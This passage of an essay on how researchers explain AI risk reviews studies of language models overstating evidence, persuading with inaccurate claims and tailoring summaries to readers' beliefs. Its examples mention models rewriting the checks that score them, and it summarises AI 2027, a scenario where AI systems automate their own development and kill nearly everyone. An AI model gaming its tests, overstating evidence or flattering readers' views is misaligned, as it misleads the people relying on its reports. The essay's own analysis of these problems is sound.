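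In a newer experiment, reported in *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read Cochrane's expert-written summaries of three reviews and answer questions on them. For three other reviews, the same people asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a summary it wrote around those questions. They understood more with the chatbot and rated its summaries more highly.

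Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. The readers also spent extra time on each subject while talking to the chatbot, and 33 of the 83 people who began the study left before the end. Still, the result fits what Tullis and Feder found about the curse of knowledge, since readers can ask a chatbot about what they don't know instead of relying on a writer to guess it.

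However, Chan and colleagues found that tailoring could also increase the amount of invented content and reinforce what readers already believed. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense, or that catastrophe is certain, might get a summary that fits that belief instead of challenging it.

### How models overstate findings

Models often write summaries that claim more than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes of wording in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Suppose a safety report says, "In our tests, two of the five models rewrote the check in some runs." A summary could broaden it in any of these ways:

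| Change | What the summary might say |
|---|---|
| Dropping the quantity | AI models rewrite the checks that score them |
| Moving from past to present | Two of the five models rewrite the check in some runs |
| Adding a recommendation | Hospitals should not rely on suppliers' tests |

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to the originals.

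The models also did worse than experts who had summarised the same medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations, a phrase that is easy to misread. The figure is an odds ratio of 4.85. If a proportion *p* of the experts' summaries contain a broad conclusion, the proportion for the models is

4.85*p* / (1 − *p* + 4.85*p*).

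With *p* at 40%, the models' proportion would be 76%, which is a large difference but less than double.

Not every broad statement is a mistake. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" leaves out the details of the trials, but it is what most patients need to know. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes in wording and did not judge whether the evidence justified them.

Lay readers may take such a sentence to mean more than its author intended. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. Laypeople thought unqualified claims applied more widely, and found them more credible, than most of the scientists did. Two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated them higher still. A researcher checking a model's draft may therefore approve "AI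 models rewrite their tests", taking it to mean that some have, while the hospital board takes it to mean that nearly all have.

The models of 2026 still overstate evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, asked seven systems to search for sources and write research reports. Another language model collected the evidence for and against each main claim from the sources that the report cited. It then scored the claim from 1, for a faithful one, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading one. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. These are the results for five of the systems on the largest set of questions:

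| System | Claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These shares may be too high. One of the human annotators who checked a sample gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the scoring model had scored that high. The systems were also writing long research reports, and nobody knows whether they would overstate as much in a page for a hospital board. Because the method differs from Peters and Chin-Yee's, comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether models have improved.

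Singha Roy and colleagues found that the models made misleading claims partly because they had not opened most of the documents they cited. Luna had opened only 19% of them, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts, which often leave out qualifications. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone reduced it nearly as much. A researcher using a model should therefore give it the whole paper and tell it to match its claims to the evidence.

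Even at the best of those error rates, explanations would still need a lot of checking. If an explanation makes ten claims and each has a 12% chance of being overstated, the chance that none is overstated is 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be.

The way a question is phrased also affects the answer. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the model overstated more when asked which of two approaches was better, because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice. "Is misuse or loss of control the bigger danger?" has the same form, so it would be better to ask for the strongest evidence on each side.

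### Editing a draft

Editing is a safer use because the researcher has already decided what to say. The largest test of whether it helps is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts or versions simplified by a model, then tested their understanding. They concluded that models can make complex information easier to understand, though Google was testing its own technology. The originals included scientific papers and legal texts, so the result doesn't show that a model would improve a draft already meant for the public.

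Simplifying can also remove something the reader needs. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that readers with a scientific background preferred a model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model had replaced precise terms, such as "NP-hard" for a class of difficult computing problems, with vaguer phrases, and experts had to edit the results. A model could similarly change "reward hacking" to "cheating", which is easier to read but suggests a motive that the AI system may not have.

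Models may also repeat exaggeration in their sources. According to *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), wording that made a medical trial sound more successful affected models' judgements of the results more than it had affected human experts'. This is a reason to give a model the technical report on an AI incident rather than the company's press release.

Despite these faults, editing a model's draft can save a lot of time. McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, found that medical writers spent over 40% less time on a summary when they started from a model's draft. The study had only ten writers, all professionals who knew what a good summary looked like, and the researchers all worked for companies in the field. Someone who doesn't know what lay readers find difficult may finish sooner only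 because she misses the problems in the draft.

An expert can get more from a language model by asking it to find problems in her draft rather than rewrite it. It could list words that a hospital board might not know, or sentences that overstate the source. The list will be incomplete, but she can judge each item, which is easier than noticing that a smooth rewrite has dropped the word "some".

### Practising on a model

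A language model can interview a researcher as often as she likes, which few trainers can do. In *LLMs as Science Journalists*, Alshomary, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to act as the journalist. No large collection of real interviews was available, so they used another model to generate a conversation between a journalist and a researcher for each of about 18,000 scientific papers, with the paper's press release as a guide. The small models then learned to produce the journalist's side.

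At first the models rarely followed up on an answer or asked how the research affected society. The team therefore trained them on pairs of questions to prefer one from each pair. If the researcher's answer had been unclear or technical, the preferred question asked for clarification. Otherwise, it asked about the effect on society.

In the first evaluation, which involved no people, the trained models interviewed another model that played the researcher. The interviews covered 500 papers. One trained model, based on Meta's Llama, asked for clarification in 81% of its questions, compared with 68% at best when the team only instructed the original model to act as a journalist. Questions about society made up 23%, up from 15% at best. This shows that the training worked as intended, but the team was counting the kinds of question it had trained the models to ask.

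Nine doctoral students in computer science then tried both the trained Llama model and the ordinary one, using a different paper of their own with each. With each model, they talked for ten minutes and then spent ten minutes writing a lay summary. Seven of the nine preferred the trained model for learning to communicate, and six were happier with the summary they wrote after using it. If each student had chosen at random, seven or more would have picked the trained model about 9% of the time. The students rated the two models equally for help with everyday language.

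The questions improved. The students' explanations may have improved too, but no lay reader scored the summaries. Nobody tested whether the students later explained better without the model, which would be evidence of transfer.

The most encouraging finding is that all nine students spent most of their conversation with the trained model answering questions. With the ordinary model, six of them mostly gave instructions, which is a good way to get a summary but not to learn to write one. That difference would matter when a board member asks an expert a question that isn't in the script.

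A language model also knows too much to be a natural stand-in for a beginner. The science student who played a ten-year-old in the Queensland exercise had the same problem on a much smaller scale. The ratings that Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues collected suggest that models don't respond to scientific claims as laypeople do. Practising on a model can help the researcher remove obvious jargon from an explanation, but the researcher still needs to try it on a few real board members to find out what they misunderstand.

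### Why persuasion is weak evidence

Language models have beaten some of the world's best debaters at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a model or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a neutral chat. The models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and a model increased it by 21p.

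Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement, donations and people's opinions of the conversation, but they did not test whether people understood the policies any better. Their results therefore don't show that models are also better at explaining.

The models seem to have won by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had returned for coaching. If the models had been better at finding the one point that mattered to a listener, they should have kept some of their advantage. The experiment rewarded including more facts, even though good explainers leave most of them out.

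Accuracy mattered little. The number of factual claims in a group of conversations predicted how persuasive they were better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when their partner was making things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with feeling that they had learned a lot. An explainer who judged her success by whether her audience felt they had learned a lot could misinform them and think the talk had gone well.

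The coaching is also the best test so far of whether people improve by practising with a model. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and read what the AI would have said instead. Again, the training changed what people did more clearly than it changed the audience. The debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. They were already highly skilled, so beginners might gain more.

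None of this shows that models explain badly. A model that can produce a relevant fact in a second could be very useful to a listener who wants to understand.

### Distrust and conflicts of interest

There is less evidence than one might expect that readers reject an explanation once they know a machine wrote it. Readers in Markowitz's study were more likely to credit a human with GPT-4's statements than with the scientists' own. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But people can find a message convincing without trusting its source, and neither finding concerns a text about the dangers of AI.

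A human byline doesn't guarantee trust either. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. A researcher who hides her use of a model gives these people another reason to distrust her if they find out. She would do better to say that a model helped with the wording and that she checked every claim.

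The conflict of interest is harder to deal with. The companies that make the best-known models also make the products whose risks the models would explain. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Even an accurate description of an incident could favor the company that made the model, for example by giving two sentences to the damage and five to the company's response.

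Models could also be biased toward exaggerating the risk, since some critics think that talk of extinction makes a company's technology sound impressive. None of the experiments above tested for either bias, so it would be wrong to assume that models protect their makers. In a simple test, researchers could give models from several companies the official reports on incidents at each company, ask for a one-page explanation of each incident, and have members of the public rate how serious the incidents were. If people consistently rated incidents as less serious when the company's own model explained them, that would be good evidence of bias.

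Until someone runs that test, an explainer can ask models from two competing companies and compare what their answers leave out. Agreement would be only mildly reassuring, because the models were trained on much of the same text and their makers share an interest in how the public sees AI.

### What gets cheaper

Language models make plain wording much easier. Training changes experts' use of jargon more convincingly than their other habits, but even that fell only slightly after 75 hours of the Connecticut course. A model can suggest replacements for every technical term in a draft within seconds. It can also offer a dozen analogies for reward hacking, or rewrite a page written for a hospital board so that it suits farmers.

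Choosing among the analogies is still hard. A model can predict what hospital boards usually care about, but it can't take into account that this board is about to sign a contract, or that its last software purchase went badly, unless someone supplies those facts. The researcher has to learn them by talking to people. She also has to decide whether a qualification would change what the board does. Models' tendency to drop qualifications does the most harm here.

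The expert may spend more of her time checking than before. Someone who used to write one explanation a month can now produce ten in an afternoon, and each may contain an overstated claim. Another model can help find these claims, but in the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, a human annotator often disagreed with the model that did the scoring. The final check needs someone who knows the evidence and a few members of the audience who don't know it.

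Language models don't make personal credibility any easier to earn. A board member may well ask a researcher, "Would you let this system near your own mother?" A model could write an excellent answer, but the board wants to know what the researcher thinks, and whether she will come back and admit it if she turns out to be wrong.

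## Which talents are scarce, and should AI organisations train researchers or recruit explainers?

An organisation that wants AI risk explained well can train its researchers, recruit professional writers or filmmakers, or pair an expert with a communicator. The best choice depends on what the organisation lacks. Many organisations that say they need communicators cannot afford to employ one.

### Is there a shortage?

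The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 31 people at organisations in the United States, Britain and the European Union that work on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Most of the organisations dealt mainly with AI. Many interviewees called a lack of skilled communicators a moderately important obstacle. Some organisations had no money for a full-time post, so whoever wrote for the public also had several other duties. Others advertised mainly within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and so didn't reach most experienced writers. Those that hired beginners struggled to find or pay for training.

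Much of this scarcity reflects a lack of money or a failure to search for talent. A group that can't afford a writer would still have none if there were ten times as many good ones. But the interviews also suggest weak practice. Many interviewees described their audience as "reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults", which is hardly narrower than "the general public". Many tested drafts on friends and relatives because they had no budget for focus groups. A relative outside the field is a better judge of clarity than a colleague, but probably a poor stand-in for a legislator.

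More recent surveys don't put explainers among the hardest people to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that people running AI safety organisations had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. Explainers may be missing from that list because there are enough of them, or because few of these organisations were looking for them.

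Job adverts have the same ambiguity. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skills attached to three years of AI safety jobs listed by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Outreach, the category closest to explaining, appeared in 6.9% of the jobs, and research in 43%. Outreach appeared in 21% of jobs at non-governmental organisations, and Zurek concluded that people with outreach backgrounds would probably find work there but not at AI companies or public institutions. The board lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could help reduce serious risks, so it may omit many ordinary communications jobs at AI companies.

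Job adverts show which skills employers are able and willing to pay for. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* also found that outreach ranked below the other popular skills. But it added that many people working on AI risk thought someone with both strong communication skills and AI knowledge could be highly valuable, a view they could hold without having the money to hire anyone.

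Zurek later reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026). The review has sections on researchers, policy staff, generalists, grant-makers and leaders, but none on communicators. It lists explaining technical issues to non-experts only as one of many skills for policy work. Hardly anyone seems to have measured the communication bottleneck that people often talk about.

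### Ability, money, time and willingness

Plenty of people want to make videos about AI risk. The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme for online video-makers and other content creators, received more than 150 applications for its first round in early 2026 and accepted 11 people. *Meet the Fellows* (2026) reports hundreds of applications for the 14 places in the second round, including some from award-winning film-makers and investigative video journalists. These applications are evidence of willingness and some video-making ability, but not of the ability to explain AI accurately.

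Some of the shortage arises because employers and candidates don't find each other, which more training wouldn't fix. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) describes recruiting for Frame's second round. To reach people who had already agreed to share their details, Singh had to ask another organisation for its list, search it by hand and copy the promising names into a separate program. Those people then had to apply to Frame and answer some of the same questions again.

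Time is also scarce. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety and gives grants to creators, reports in *AI safety comms work that I would be excited to see* that most AI safety organisations have no in-house communicators and give communication low priority. These organisations worry that creators who don't know the field will handle their research irresponsibly, but are reluctant to spend time vetting and supervising them. Creators have no clear way to earn a living from the subject.

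Some researchers don't want to explain AI risk to the public. A few interviewees at existential-risk organisations said that colleagues saw planned communication as opposed to seeking the truth. A storytelling course would do little to change such a researcher's mind. It might confirm the suspicion, since stories can persuade people without teaching them much.

An organisation can find out which shortage it has by looking at its last attempt to hire. If it never advertised, it was short of money or interest. If good candidates turned the job down, the pay or the cause put them off. It has evidence of a shortage of ability only if it advertised widely, offered proper pay and still found that lay readers couldn't understand the candidates' work. None of the surveys report such a test. Zurek heard that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's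 expectations, but those expectations usually include knowing the field and sharing its goals.

### How rare is the whole package?

A single person who can do everything is bound to be rare. Imagine 10,000 people with some connection to AI. One in ten knows the evidence well enough to be accurate, one in ten can explain things well, one in ten has the standing to be believed by a particular audience, and one in ten is willing and has the time. If these qualities are unrelated, the expected number of people with all four is

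10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

In reality they are probably related. The general calculation starts with the share who are accurate, then multiplies by the share of *those* people who explain well, and so on. The figures below are invented, but each quality could still belong to one person in ten overall:

| Relation between the qualities | Accurate | Of those, skilled | Of those, credible | Of those, willing | People out of 10,000 |
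|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Tend to go together | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 40 |
| Tend to exclude one another | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.25 |

The most and least favourable cases differ by a factor of 160, even though each talent is equally common in both. The qualities may go together, because people who like explaining do more of it, gain a reputation and get invited back. But years of specialist work also strengthen the curse of knowledge, and the most knowledgeable people may have employers who don't let them speak freely.

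Employers may underestimate how often experts write well if they judge from the people they interview. Someone who is neither an expert nor a good writer rarely gets an interview, and someone who is both probably has a job already. Most of the remaining candidates will have only one of the two qualities, so expertise and good writing can seem to exclude each other even if they are unrelated in the population.

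The standard matters as much as the correlation. A hospital board doesn't need one of the best explainers in the country. If the organisation accepts anyone in the top fifth on each quality instead of the top tenth, the expected number of people who qualify rises from 1 to 16, if the qualities are unrelated.

In this example, if training raised the share of skilled explainers from 10% to 15%, the expected number of people with all four traits would rise from 1 to 1.5. That is an optimistic assumption, given the results of the courses tested so far. Giving twice as many people the time and permission to speak would raise the number to 2. Pairing experts with writers does better than either, because the expert no longer has to be a skilled writer and the writer needs neither expertise nor standing. About ten of the 10,000 people are accurate, credible and willing, and about a hundred are skilled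 and willing, which is enough for ten pairs. This assumes that any expert can work with any writer, which is doubtful.

### Training researchers

Researchers already know the evidence, so they can answer unexpected questions. They can also say what would change their minds, and an audience can hold them to it later. Judging by the Engage course, a researcher with a particular talk to give may improve it a good deal with a few weeks of work.

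The main objection to training researchers is that the likely gain may not justify the time it takes them. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones was holding organisations back. Legislators would also most want to hear from these senior researchers. Sending twenty of them on a course as long as Connecticut's would take 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks, and an audience might not notice any difference. Giving each of them one day of help with an upcoming talk would take about 160 hours.

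AI organisations may spend their money better by finding researchers who already explain well than by training all of them. Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Each could give a five-minute explanation to a small group of lay listeners, who would then answer questions about it. The top 5% would be at least 100 people. The organisers would need several listeners for each speaker, given how much the Connecticut raters disagreed, and a second round to rule out speakers who were lucky in the first. Even so, the test would cost far less than a semester of teaching. It would also identify good explainers among people whom the field currently selects for research ability alone.

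It would not make them willing, however. A young researcher who turns out to be good at explaining may reasonably fear that doing it will slow their research career. Employers would have to count the work towards promotion or pay for the hours.

### Recruiting people who can already explain

BlueDot would rather help people who are already great at writing, filming and editing move into AI safety than teach others to make content. It gave creators more than $200,000 in six months and hoped to triple that by the end of the year. This preference fits the evidence on training. Courses have barely changed participants' delivery or sentence structure, so it makes sense to hire people who have spent years developing those skills. Outsiders may also find it easier than experts to notice jargon and guess what the audience cares about.

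BlueDot has a stake in this view, because its courses teach the subject to newcomers, but others share it. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues for recruiting mid-career professionals, including communicators, and suggests that a week of reading and a weekend workshop might teach them enough about AI safety. Several employers Barnes surveyed said that, except for technical research jobs, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough background to someone with talent or a few years of relevant experience.

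The weakness of this strategy is that a newcomer can learn so little in that time. A week of reading might well be enough to describe reward hacking, but it is unlikely to teach someone which of a specialist's five caveats a board can do without, or how to spot that an impressive new result came from a badly designed test. The employers were also talking about who could be hired for jobs in general, not about who could explain a disputed finding without supervision. A skilled film-maker's mistakes are harder to catch than a beginner's because the film around them is polished.

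Recruiters may also choose people for their opinions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley, California, where creators who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change and technology got advice on spreading the message that AI could wipe out humanity. That is closer to campaigning than explaining. Campaigning is legitimate, but a viewer who learns that a group with a cause paid for the video may trust it less, and a creator who depends on that group's money has a reason not to present the sceptics' best arguments.

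Experience and shared goals are also hard to find in one person. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers filling senior operations jobs mostly have to choose between beginners who share the organisation's aims and experienced people who don't. Experience seems the safer choice for a communicator who works from material that researchers supply, because the organisation can check a script for accuracy, but sharing its aims won't help the writer make a dull script interesting.

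Some audiences would rather hear from someone they already trust than from a researcher or a film-maker. Climate Outreach, a British charity, surveyed 10,385 people about climate change, divided the public into seven groups by their values and identified whom each group trusts. It shares the results for free and trains trusted messengers to use them. AI safety groups seem to have no close equivalent. A doctor who has learned enough about AI to explain one problem with medical software might reach a hospital board that would ignore a popular video-maker. The doctor would, however, need to recognise questions that went beyond what they had learned.

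### What the programmes have achieved

Most of the new programmes for AI communicators recruit people who already have an audience or a trade. The advertisement for the first round of the Frame Fellowship offered eight weeks in San Francisco with a stipend and paid flights, housing, meals and production costs. Fellows shared a workspace and met established creators such as Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years.

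Frame's co-founder reports the results in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* (2026). The 11 fellows produced more than 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, which received an estimated seven million views. Each fellow averaged about three pieces a week, with about 27,000 views per piece. Many fellows' audiences grew to between two and 12 times their earlier size, and 60% of the fellows received further funding, contracts or partnerships.

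The output is impressive, but the figures come from the person who ran the programme and was raising money for the next round. Frame chose people who were good at attracting viewers, and there is no comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place. ControlAI, a campaign group that supported some of the fellows afterwards, was also a partner of the fellowship, so the follow-on money is not a wholly independent endorsement. Nobody reports having checked the 260 pieces for accuracy or asked viewers what they learned.

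The co-founder's main lesson was to concentrate on inputs, such as more videos, more experiments and faster feedback, and let results follow. Making three videos a week gives a creator practice, but the platform's feedback mostly measures views and viewing time, so a fellow who learns quickly from it will learn to hold attention. To learn to explain, the fellow would need equally fast feedback on what viewers had understood. For its second round, due to run from August to November 2026, Frame plans to match each fellow with particular mentors and place some fellows inside AI safety organisations. That would at least give an expert the chance to object to a mistake before it reaches thousands of people.

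The Tarbell Fellowship places journalists in major newsrooms, where an editor can reject a weak story. This protects readers from a writer's enthusiasm, though the editor may know less about AI than the fellow does. The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator funds creators to raise awareness and understanding of AI. They have more independence than they would in a newsroom, but the institute is a campaign group, so viewers should know who is paying. Neither programme seems to have published a test of whether its participants explain AI better than similar people who didn't take part.

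80,000 Hours took the more conventional route of employing staff to make videos. In May 2026, *Scriptwriter Support Roles*, from its channel AI in Context, advertised for a "pair writer" to help the regular presenter, Aric Floyd, research, draft and revise scripts. The channel was therefore dividing up the work even among communicators. Koehler, in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (2026), calls staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours had recently grown to 50 staff and was advertising for several teams at once, so its shortage was partly the result of rapid expansion.

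### What a minute of attention costs

Funders who have to choose between these projects naturally want to compare them. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made an attempt in 2025. He started with the total time people spent watching each channel:

viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × share of each video watched.

Where creators didn't supply the share of a video that people watched, he assumed it was 33%. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom*, for example, is 27 minutes long and has had about 500,000 views. That assumption gives 4.5 million minutes of viewing. If the film cost $20,000, which is probably an overestimate, each dollar bought 225 minutes of viewing.

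Abramovitch then multiplied the minutes by three weights, for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far he agreed with that message. He estimated that good channels produced between 150 and 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar, and compared that with other ways of buying attention:

| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, after weighting | 150 to 300 |
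| Paying people $6 an hour to watch | 10 |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | about 8 |
| Advertising during the Super Bowl | about 8, or 24 after weighting |

The top row is weighted, so it is not directly comparable with the unweighted figures below it. Abramovitch estimated that Robert Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and been watched for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because people in the field kept naming Miles when asked about AI safety video-makers. That weight alone raises the figure from 32 to about 380. He gave the audience of Rational Animations, an animation studio that had spent $4.4 million, a weight of 4. Abramovitch rightly published his spreadsheet so that others could enter their own weights, since the results depend so heavily on one person's judgement.

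A creator who had done badly in the ranking said that some of the underlying data were also wrong. He said Abramovitch had undercounted the viewer-minutes for his short videos by a factor of about ten and recorded a cost of $24,000 instead of $8,000. Correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389, which moved him from well below the good channels to above them. He added that viewers watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not 33%, and that some podcasts in the ranking had bought views with advertising. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but his objections were specific and easy to check.

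The people who produced the estimates also had an interest in the result, since they wanted to fund more videos and the estimates made videos look like a bargain. Abramovitch makes grants through Manifund, a funding platform whose popular projects include AI safety videos. Austin Chen of Manifund worked on the estimates with him and later co-founded the Frame Fellowship. A fellow's appeal for donations on Manifund lists Manifund and Mox, a San Francisco venue, among the organisations presenting Frame. Mox had advertised a creator fellowship by claiming that each dollar spent on AI safety videos bought about 120 minutes of attention, which it called an "opportunity for attention arbitrage". None of this makes the figures false, and Manifund was open about its plans.

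The figures are also averages of channels' past results, as Abramovitch acknowledges. A few popular videos can account for much of a channel's total, so further funding may achieve far less per dollar than past funding did.

### Why watching is not understanding

Even a perfect count of viewer-minutes would not measure how well a video explains its subject. Percy, commenting on the estimates, pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs. He thought "cost per view" described the estimates more accurately than "cost-effectiveness". Watch time has the same weakness as time on the page had for the Israeli scientists' articles.

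The creator who corrected Abramovitch's figures objected to viewer-minutes for a different reason. His *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) argues that funders who want people to act should count actions. His best example is a video by a small channel called Siliconversations, devoted entirely to urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. At most 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video with about 18 times as many views apparently produced far fewer.

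Although the number of emails sent is a sensible measure for a campaign, it is a poor one for an explainer, because a viewer can send a prepared email in 17 seconds, as the video's title advertised, without knowing how an AI system might cause harm.

A funder who cares about explanation could instead estimate the cost of each additional person who understands:

cost per person = *C* / [*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)],

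where *C* is the cost of the video, *N* is the number of viewers, *p*₁ is the share of viewers who can answer questions about the idea afterwards, and *p*₀ is the share of similar people who can answer them without having watched. According to Abramovitch, AI in Context's first big film cost about $126,000, including staff time. If a million people saw a film at that price and it raised the share who understood by five percentage points, each additional person would cost $2.52. If it raised the share by half a point, each would cost $25.20, with exactly the same number of viewer-minutes.

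A funder could estimate *p*₁ and *p*₀ without much difficulty by paying a few hundred people from the intended audience, showing half of them the film and the other half something unrelated, and asking everyone the same questions a week later. Paid viewers may concentrate more than people at home, so the test would probably overstate the film's effect, but this would be true of every film tested that way. The test would be cheap compared with a production budget of $126,000.

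### Pairing, and the case of *AI 2027*

The best-known product of pairing researchers with writers in this field is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published online in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast when AI systems might be able to take over AI research, how fast progress would go after that and what goals the systems might have. Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, rewrote the material as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. The story follows the company month by month until its AI systems have automated most of their own development, then splits into two endings, in one of which the AI kills nearly everyone.

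The division of labour helped the report reach a wide audience. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview the next month that he had read it. Several video-makers adapted it, and AI in Context made a $126,000 film about it. In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Frame's co-founder describes turning down a six-figure consulting job and moving to the San Francisco area after reading it, a rare response to a research report full of forecasts.

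How much readers understood is harder to judge. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, the creator describes listening to a podcast about *AI 2027*, reading the whole text, watching two films of it and then cutting clips from interviews with Kokotajlo. He noticed more each time but still felt that he lacked much of the background research. He was a keen professional who already knew the field, whereas a casual viewer of one film has probably learned the plot but much less about why anyone believes it.

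The critics mostly attacked the forecasts. In June 2025 a physicist who writes as "titotal" argued that part of the model behind the dates assumed an accelerating curve, which would reach extreme abilities within a few years almost regardless of where it started. The forecasters accepted some of his points and revised the model. Alexander's writing could not have prevented the model's flaws and may have made their effects worse, because a clear and gripping account spreads an expert's mistakes to a much larger audience. Pairing an expert who can't write with a writer solves the writing problem, but someone outside the pair still needs to check the expert's work.

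A forecast can spread its probability over many years, but a story also has to place each event in a particular month. AI 2027 treated 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for its main events, and said in a note that its authors' median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and puts 60% on later years, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event probably won't happen that year. The title gives the year without the odds, and many readers took it as a prediction.

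A different process might have kept that qualification clear to readers. Before the writer starts, the expert could list the few statements that must stay in every draft, such as "we think it will probably happen later than this". The writer could then ask the expert about anything a stranger would find puzzling. Finally, people outside the field could read the result and say when they thought the authors expected these events. If most of them answered "2027", the expert and writer would know that the qualification was still unclear.

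Even a good pairing of researcher and writer is less useful once the text is finished. The writer can't help the researcher when a legislator asks an awkward question, and if the organisation sends the writer alone, the researcher can't help the writer. Pairing also takes up two people's time and tends to produce arguments over who has the last word. It is therefore better suited to a film, article or prepared talk that thousands of people will see than to a committee hearing, where the researcher needs to explain without help.
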